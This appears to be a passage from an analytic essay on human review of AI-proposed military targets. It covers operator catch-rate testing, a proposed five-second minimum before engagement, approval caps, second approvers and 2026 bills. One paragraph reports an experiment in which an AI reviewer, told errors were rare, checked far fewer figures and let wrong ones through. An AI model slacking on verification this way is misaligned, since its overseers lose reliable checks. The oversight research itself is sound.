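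### A blind second review of approvals

Investigators can also use genuine proposals instead of planting false ones in the queue. They draw approvals at random, mix in some refusals, remove the machine's label and the operator's answer, and ask experienced analysts to judge each file with as much time as they need. The share of approvals that the analysts would have refused estimates how often operators approved wrong attacks.

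If analysts examine 200 approvals from a log like that of Case A and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that at most 1.5% of approvals were wrong. Operators also correctly refused 1.8% of proposals, so at most about 3.3% of all proposals were wrong, and the operators caught at least 55% of those. To show that the operators caught 90%, the analysts would have to examine about 1,450 approvals and find no mistakes.

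Second reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when the operator is good. If analysts wrongly reject 1% of correct approvals, they will wrongly flag about ten in every 1,000 approvals from Case A, where only two are really wrong. The disputed files therefore need a further review. Reviewers can also all make the same mistake. In one of Dong and colleagues' videos, the narrator placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation when they scored the video without help, but the AI flagged the error.

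A second review establishes whether the evidence in the file supported the approval, which is close to the legal question because the duty to verify concerns what an attacker could feasibly have checked at the time. It does not establish who was in the building. After a refusal, an army can sometimes learn more by following the vehicle it decided not to attack to see where it goes.

### The same cases without the machine's advice

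An officer may approve a mistaken target because the software misled them or because the evidence is too poor for anyone to judge. To tell which, researchers can take past proposals they know to be correct or mistaken and show a random half with the machine's label and the rest without it. If officers reject 70 of 100 mistaken targets without the label but only 30 with it, the label has led them to miss 40 more. If they reject only 30 either way, the label is not the problem, and the officers need better images or more training.

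*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, recommends periodically measuring reviewers' unaided catch rate. It also suggests having reviewers record a judgement before they see the machine's recommendation, so that each case allows a comparison between their initial and final judgements. If officers reject 12% of images before seeing the software's proposals but then refuse only 2% of those proposals, they have usually given way to the software when they disagreed with it. Only cases with known answers can show whether they were right to do so.

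The order of the two judgements can distort the result. Dong and colleagues found that the experts' average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73 after they saw the AI's unaltered scores, but nobody scored the videos a second time without the AI, so practice may explain some of the gain. Natural machine errors cause another problem, because they tend to occur on images that people also find hard. The West Point researchers avoided this by making the advice right or wrong at random.

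To find out what the software never proposed, some officers would have to search the original video.

### Several operators and one queue

If several officers review the same proposals separately, differences in their refusals cannot come from differences in the machine. Capture-recapture, a method ecologists use to count fish, can also use the overlap in their refusals to estimate how many mistakes all of them missed.

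Suppose Officers X and Y each reviewed the same 1,000 proposals, and analysts then checked their refusals. The analysts found that X had refused 30 wrong proposals and Y had refused 24, with 18 refused by both. X therefore caught 18 of the 24 that Y caught, or 75%. If X caught 75% of all the wrong proposals, there were 40 in total. Together the officers caught 36, so about four got past both.

The estimate assumes that X's chance of catching a mistake does not depend on whether Y caught it. Officers with the same training usually notice the same obvious errors, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low. If neither officer would ever recognise a water tank, the estimate leaves out mistakes involving water tanks. The estimate of four is therefore a minimum, and an army could get a better one by pairing officers with different backgrounds.

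### One operator, easy and doubtful proposals

Targeting software often attaches a confidence score to each proposal, and testers can measure how often proposals at each level are wrong. An operator who examines proposals should refuse more of the doubtful ones. The table compares an operator who refuses 80% of mistaken proposals and 1% of sound ones with an operator who refuses 3% of all proposals at random.

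| Machine's confidence | Error share | Refusals by the operator who checks | Refusals at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 1.8% | 3% |
| Medium | 5% | 5.0% | 3% |
| Low | 20% | 16.8% | 3% |

Because R = f + q·(h − f), the refusal rate of the operator who checks rises in a straight line with the error share q. The slope is h − f, here 79%, and the intercept is f, here 1%, so an investigator who knows the error shares can recover both h and f from ordinary logs. The random operator's refusal rate does not change with the error share.

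This assumes that operators catch the same share of mistakes at every confidence level. They probably catch fewer in blurred images, where the software also tends to be unsure, which flattens the line and makes a careful operator look worse. If the score is on the screen, an inattentive operator can look careful by refusing low scores without opening the file. Investigators can hide the score for a while, or check whether the proposals the operator refused within each level were the wrong ones.

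### Before and after a software update

An update changes the machine while the operators stay the same. Suppose a new version raises the share of wrong proposals from 2% to 8%. An operator who catches 90% of the wrong proposals and mistakenly refuses 1% of the correct ones should go from refusing 2.8% of all proposals to about 8.1%. If the refusal rate stays at 2.8%, the operator is now catching at most 35% of the wrong proposals, even if every refusal is right.

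Decision times are harder to interpret after the machine improves. Lijo models a worker who searches for an error until further checking is no longer worthwhile. In that model, sensible checking time falls with the logarithm of the error share. If finding an error takes a minute on average, a tenfold drop in the error share justifies checking for 2.3 minutes less. A shorter decision time after a good update may therefore be reasonable. But the worker in this model uses the whole improvement to save time and lets through as many mistakes per hundred drafts as before, until the machine is so good that checking stops altogether.

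Announcing an update can by itself change how operators behave. In Lijo's experiment, an AI reviewer checked drafts against company filings. When it was told that errors were a tenth as common as they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. Lijo did not test people, but the cadets at West Point also followed an adviser more when they heard that it was well tested.

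A new screen layout can also change decision times, even if the machine stays the same. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people who used a redesigned display to check the work of AI agents found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

Comparing strikes in Somalia before and after Maven cannot isolate the software's effect, because the rules for approving strikes were loosened in the same year. An army could better measure the effect of an update by giving the new version to half its crews, chosen at random, a month before the rest. A change in the war would then affect both halves, so a gap between them would point to the update.

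### What military testers measure

Under US Department of Defense (DoD) guidance, testing has to cover the people who use a system as well as its software. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (DoD, 2025), a guidebook on testing during development, lists human-machine teaming and calibrated trust among the areas that testers should examine. Trust is calibrated when people rely on a machine as far as its accuracy warrants. DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) sets procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems in operational conditions. A later DoD guidebook (2025) covers the testing of autonomous systems and the policies that apply to them, including Directive 3000.09.

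*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes measures that include the rate at which operators catch seeded faults over time and their override rate compared with the machine's measured error rate. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. Over thousands of proposals that conclusion is nearly always right, but a run of 50 approvals is too short to prove it.

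A military requirement could combine these measures with a sample size. For example, each crew might have to reject at least 90 of 100 seeded errors and no more than 10 of 500 sound proposals, and repeat the test after every major update. A crew that caught exactly 90 errors could still have a true catch rate as low as about 82%, so the requirement would also have to state whether the commander is relying on the 90% or the 82%.

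## Proposals for a minimum time before an engagement

Testing can show how often a crew misses the machine's mistakes, but it does not give more time to a crew that has two seconds for each proposal. Some reformers therefore want the law to guarantee operators a minimum amount of time. The most specific proposal comes from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which asked Congress in April 2026 to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement.

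### What the five-second rule would require

In ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, the analyst Jacqueline Viteznik proposes that a weapon be unable to engage until five seconds after the machine recommends an attack. The rule would apply to lethal decisions about people and "platforms" (vehicles, ships and aircraft) when the engagement is not time-critical. She exempts defences against munitions already in flight, such as Trophy and Iron Fist, which protect armoured vehicles by destroying incoming rockets within milliseconds, and the systems that shoot down rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds within seconds of detecting them. A five-second pause would often let these munitions reach their targets.

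A commander could waive the rule when the mission required it, but would have to notify Congress. ARI compares this with the notice Congress already receives about covert action and cyber operations. The group also wants to shift the burden of justification to armies that remove a person from the decision. But it leaves open whether one waiver would cover a single mission or a whole campaign, and a waiver lasting a year would hardly constrain a commander.

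ARI's two papers also leave unclear whether an operator's silence would count as consent. One treats approval mode as the legal baseline, while the other requires only that five seconds pass between the recommendation and the engagement. A veto-mode weapon that waits five seconds and then fires unless someone stops it would satisfy the second paper's wording but violate the first's. A statute would have to choose between them, because under the second wording an attack would proceed even if the operator was looking at another screen.

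ARI calls time "a necessary but insufficient condition" for scrutiny and does not claim that five seconds guarantees it. It says operators also need training, a screen that shows the basis for each recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question the recommendations. It is hard to dispute that half a second is too short for an operator to use any of these.

Five seconds is still only enough time to read about 20 words at an ordinary speed. An operator could lawfully approve a proposal every five seconds, or 720 an hour, which is nine times the best rate of the Maven specialist quoted earlier. The officer who spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would easily have complied.

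### The evidence for the number

ARI says that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. It takes these figures mainly from research on drivers of automated cars, who must sometimes take back control at short notice. Viteznik calls this a close civilian analogue and acknowledges that research on weapons is limited.

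Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, showed animated clips of a three-lane motorway to 34 people at an engineering university. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds (none lasted five) and showed four or six other cars. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster or about the same speed.

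The table shows how much participants improved between one clip length and a longer one, measured in standard deviations of the differences between each person's paired scores. A negative number means they did slightly worse with the longer clip.

| What participants reproduced | 1 to 3 seconds | 3 to 7 seconds | 7 to 12 seconds | 12 to 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of cars | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.59 | −0.07 |
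| Positions of the cars | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.58 | −0.19 |
| Speeds of the cars | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Overall layout | −0.01 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.15 |

On three of the four measures, participants gained less between three and seven seconds than between seven and twelve. Only their grasp of the overall layout improved in the way ARI's account would predict. A legislator could also use the study to defend other minimum times, because participants knew which lane each car was in after three seconds and got no better with more time, while their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

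Lu and colleagues declined to recommend a general figure, because the time people needed depended strongly on how complex the traffic was. They also warned that their results might underestimate the time needed, since their participants were alert, expected the test and had nothing else to do. Participants who felt they had enough time were not reliably more accurate, which is a reason not to set a minimum by asking operators how long they need.

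An operator's task is also harder than the one in the driving study. Viteznik describes three levels of awareness: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. The study mainly tested the first. Its judgements of speed touched on prediction, and they took the longest to form. An officer deciding whether a truck is heading for a convoy or merely passing it needs that kind of judgement.

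Experiments in which drivers took over a car support five seconds somewhat better. Lu and colleagues cite one in which few drivers coped safely with a hazard after two seconds' warning, but drivers given five or eight seconds did considerably better. In another, drivers needed at least eight seconds to notice a hidden pedestrian hazard as reliably as people who had been driving all along. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) estimate that visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness. In non-emergency handovers, drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to EE World Online, a trade publication summarising research by Eriksson and Stanton. Because drivers vary so much, any single figure will be far too short for some people.

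ARI relies for its upper limit on Bryant and Smith's *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (2011), a study for the Canadian defence department. Viteznik takes from it that waiting about ten seconds can have real drawbacks. But nobody in the experiment had to wait before firing. Twenty-four volunteers guarded a simulated checkpoint, where they had to shoot enemies and spare friendly soldiers, and could consult a handheld map of friendly positions. In two of the four rounds, the map was ten seconds out of date. Participants then shot significantly more friendly soldiers, even when the researchers had told them about the lag. They still hit more than 90% of enemies.

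The experiment is good evidence that old information is dangerous, but it does not show that a ten-second pause is too long, because an operator whose screen keeps updating has newer information at the end of the pause than at the start. Bryant and Smith did not analyse how long participants took to respond, and they described their choice of ten seconds as "somewhat arbitrary". Neither study therefore supports five seconds as the minimum time before a weapons engagement. Five seconds is a plausible guess at the delay a military would tolerate, and ARI's description of it as "operationally cheap" suggests that limiting disruption to operations was a major reason for choosing it.

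### Five seconds and the Patriot

ARI's main historical example is the Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003. ARI says the operator had less than ten seconds between the detection of the target and the interceptor's impact, and adds that an operator cannot take in a recommendation and override it in ten seconds or less. By that reasoning, a legal minimum of five seconds would be too short. Viteznik partly concedes this, writing that the minimum "doesn't fix that problem, but it can make a fix possible".

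The ten seconds include the time the computer took to classify the aircraft and the time the interceptor took to reach it, so the operator may have had only two or three seconds to decide. Reserving five seconds for the operator would then be an improvement. However, if the British inquiry was right that the crew had about a minute, they shot down the aircraft despite having far more than five seconds.

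The exemption for defensive systems is a larger problem. ARI would exempt defences against incoming missiles, and the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the five-second rule would probably not have applied to the accident ARI uses to argue for it. An exemption that depends on the software's classification removes the pause whenever the software mistakes an aircraft for a missile. Congress could reduce this risk by exempting particular short-range weapons, such as systems that protect a single vehicle, instead of exempting categories of target.

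ARI also describes a second Patriot accident in the same war, in which a short delay might well have helped. After the first shootdown, the Army kept launchers on standby so that nothing would fire without a deliberate human step. An officer then ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the system would then engage automatically, and it engaged a target. A five-second warning before launch would have given the officer a chance to cancel. Cancelling a launch nobody intended takes much less thought than working out whether a radar track is a missile or a returning jet, so the rule may be more useful against slips of this kind than against errors of judgement.

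### Whether people use a compulsory wait

Experiments outside the armed forces suggest that delays can reduce uncritical agreement with a machine, though the details differ from ARI's proposal. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to look at photographs of meals and replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first. Together, these three obstacles significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, but people still accepted some that they would have avoided working alone.

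Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so operators would probably press an army to remove such designs. The obstacles also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than those who don't. If soldiers respond the same way, a compulsory pause will be least helpful to the operators most inclined to approve proposals without checking them.

The 30-second wait came before the AI's answer, when participants had nothing to copy. But under ARI's rule, the five seconds start when the recommendation appears, so the operator would be looking at it the whole time.

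*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested a pause that came after the advice. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients. Each person answered alone, saw an AI's answer, could change their own, and then learned who had been right. They also rated their trust in the AI after each case. Doctors switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. A ten-second pause, imposed only when participants had reported high trust, reduced the share of the AI's wrong answers that they adopted. Slowing people down when their trust was low did not stop them from rejecting correct advice.

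This result is encouraging for a pause that targets the riskiest moments, but an army would struggle to copy it. Srinivasan and Thomason could not infer people's trust accurately enough from their behaviour alone, so a targeting system could not rely on its logs to decide when to slow an officer down. Their participants had also chosen an answer before the AI gave one, so they could use the pause to compare the two, whereas an operator in approval mode may have only the machine's answer.

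Extra time seems to help when people have relevant knowledge of their own. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites an experiment in which people with more time for each task relied more on what they knew and less on the AI's recommendation. None of these experiments tested a five-second delay or a decision to use force.

Some operators will just wait for the button to unlock, and the log will no longer show who they are. Engineers could preserve this information by letting operators press "approve" at any time and holding the weapon until the five seconds have passed. The log would still show that an officer had approved after 0.8 seconds, and the officer would have the remaining 4.2 seconds to reconsider. But an officer who has already pressed the button may stop looking.

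### Lost speed and false assurance

The main military objection to a minimum time is that it would slow forces down in a fight. ARI admits that if China or Russia fields weapons that engage at machine speed, a five-second minimum would put American forces at a disadvantage. It replies that American systems already have delays, for example from slow data links, and that even fast air-defence systems leave supervisors a few seconds. This reply is only partly convincing, because adding to an existing delay could still put forces at a disadvantage.

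A five-second minimum would barely slow a bombing campaign. For the 13,000 targets that American forces struck in Iran, it would have added at most about 18 hours of waiting in total, spread across all the operators and all the weeks of the campaign. The delay is serious only when two sides are racing to shoot first. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 140 metres in five seconds. ARI's exemption may or may not cover a drone that explodes on impact, because such a drone is both a platform and a munition, and a statute would have to classify it as one or the other.

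The same distinction applies to much of the worry about enemies who have no such rule. An enemy's faster software gives it no advantage over an officer who is deciding whether to bomb a warehouse that will still be there tomorrow. It might in a duel between ships or drones, and the commander could then use the waiver. The risk is that an opponent who keeps up pressure everywhere would make the waiver permanent, and Congress would receive routine notices that nobody reads.

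The objection that a minimum time would give false assurance is harder to answer. Once a law specifies five seconds, an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour can say that each one received the review the law requires. Commanders may also treat the minimum as the normal time. ARI replies that the figure is a floor and that the services can require more. Congress could strengthen that reply by stating in the statute that waiting five seconds does not prove that anyone verified the target. The duty to do everything feasible to verify a target should still apply when the minimum time has been met, just as a driver who keeps to the speed limit can still be guilty of careless driving.

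### Longer times for riskier targets

A military could vary the minimum, making it longer when a mistake would be worse. ARI itself suggests longer windows when there are many civilians, the action is hard to reverse or the type of target is especially ambiguous. The driving research supports the general idea, because participants found denser traffic harder to reproduce.

If the minimum time depends on the targeting software's estimate of how many civilians are nearby, software that misses a school also shortens the time operators have to notice it. A safer rule would use features that are hard to get wrong, such as whether the target is a building or a moving vehicle. Armies would rarely lose a target by waiting at least several minutes before striking a building. The rule might also allow a shorter wait before launching a missile that operators can divert in flight, as long as someone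 keeps examining the target until it is too late to divert the missile.

### Limits on approvals per hour

A cap on how many attacks one person may approve in an hour would address the queue of proposals, which a minimum time for each proposal does not. An officer could read about 22 files in an hour if each took 160 seconds, like the imaginary file. The 18th Airborne Corps' goal of 1,000 decisions an hour requires 50 from each member of a 20-person cell. Under a cap of 22 approvals, the cell could meet that goal only if its members refused or set aside at least 28 of every 50 proposals.

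The cap should count only approvals, so that refusing a target doesn't reduce the number an officer can approve. An officer limited to 22 approvals would also have a reason to save them for the targets with the strongest evidence, which a five-second wait would not give them.

A cap has weaknesses. An officer could use up the hour's 22 approvals in two minutes, so the cap works better combined with a minimum time. Commanders could also evade it by appointing more approvers with less training. When an armoured column appears, an officer may have good reason to approve far more than 22 attacks in an hour, so the rule would need an exception for an attack in progress. At the Iran campaign's average pace of about 13 targets an hour, one officer at a time could have stayed within the cap, with three shifts covering the full day.

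### Checks before the approval button works

A system could block an approval until the operator has completed a specific step, and a draft law in Congress takes this approach. According to Sputnik's *美国国会希望限制人工智能在使用致命武器决策中的作用* (2026), a Russian state media report relaying the American outlet Axios, the draft would require a person to make the final decision to use lethal force. For the first five years after the law passed, commanders would also have to use information obtained without AI to confirm any target that AI proposed. Missile defence would be exempt. The report gives no minimum time.

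Requiring commanders to confirm a target with information obtained without AI would leave better evidence than requiring a delay, because an inspector could look up the photograph or intercepted call a commander relied on and judge whether it supported the attack. However, the rule would be hard to write. If software has already drawn boxes around the vehicles in a drone's video, it is debatable whether the video counts as information obtained without AI. An informant's report would count, but if the same report had led the software to the target, it would not independently confirm the target.

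A good check can also take less than five seconds. In Bryant and Smith's first experiment, volunteers did the same task with and without a device on their rifle that lit up if they pressed a key while aiming at a friendly soldier. They shot fewer friends and more enemies with it. A similar system for vehicles returns a result in under a second. But such devices can only confirm that a target is friendly, since the absence of a light may mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transmitter has failed.

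The system could also require a written reason that states which visible feature identifies the object as a launcher and when the newest image was taken. If it required only a general reason, officers would soon paste "confirmed hostile" into every box. An officer who has to enter the date may notice that the image is a month old.

The most demanding check is to make officers record their own judgement before they see the machine's answer. In one experiment that *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs* cites, people who did this took no longer than when they saw the AI's recommendation first, although other research has found it slower. The paper also warns that experts who have already worked hard on a decision may pay less attention to the recommendation and so catch fewer of their own mistakes.

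### A second approver

Two people examining a proposal at the same time can give it twice the human attention without taking longer. When software identifies someone remotely by their face or other physical features, the European Union's AI Act requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police. The Act does not cover military systems.

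For targeting, the most important requirement is that the two officers decide separately. A second officer who sees that a colleague has approved has one more reason to agree, so the system should hide the first answer. Ideally, it should show the second officer different evidence, such as the raw video instead of the written summary. Requiring both officers to approve would also lose some valid targets. If each officer independently refuses 1% of valid targets, the pair will refuse about 2%, or about ten more per thousand than one officer would alone.

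### Tactical patience

Stewart and Hinds, a military adviser and a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, argue more broadly for slowing down. Armed forces use the term "tactical patience" for deliberately slowing an operation to avoid civilian casualties. Stewart and Hinds argue that extra time lets soldiers see more, understand more and develop more options, and that it matters throughout the chain of decisions, including at the end.

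Their example is the American drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that his forces "did not have the luxury of time to develop pattern of life", meaning an assessment of who comes and goes around a place, and when. No computer can speed up that assessment, because it requires watching people go about their day in real time. Older video of Kabul would not have helped either, since the Taliban takeover and the evacuation had changed how people moved around the city. A longer pause before approval would have achieved little, because the evidence the approver needed did not yet exist.

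Supporters of a minimum time dispute the claim that AI protects civilians by freeing up time for the final decision. They argue that staff officers come to understand a situation by working through it, so if software does that work in seconds, the commander may have an extra hour but understand the situation less. More time also lets people at risk take shelter or leave, if they receive a warning.

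Stewart and Hinds give less weight to the risk of waiting. In Kabul, commanders believed they were watching a car bomb on its way to attack the airport. If they had been right, waiting could have killed many people. Tactical patience also does not specify a minimum time that a law could set. An army could still record how long anyone had watched a site before the software proposed it, and require longer observation before an attack on a house than on a tank in open country.

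### Bills and negotiations in 2026

The main American proposals of 2026 concern who must decide, and most include little about how long the decision should take. In June, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) reported in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July 2026). In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a think tank, calls for the annual defence bill to include safeguards for safety, ethics and compliance with the law.

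An instant approval would satisfy a rule about authority, so such a rule needs a second rule about review. Drafts in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva are similarly general. They have called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves each government to decide how much time the context requires. Since 2021, the Red Cross has recommended that states limit how long autonomous weapons may operate and over how large an area. The time limit restricts how long a weapon may search for targets, but a weapon could comply with it and still leave its operator no time to consider each target.
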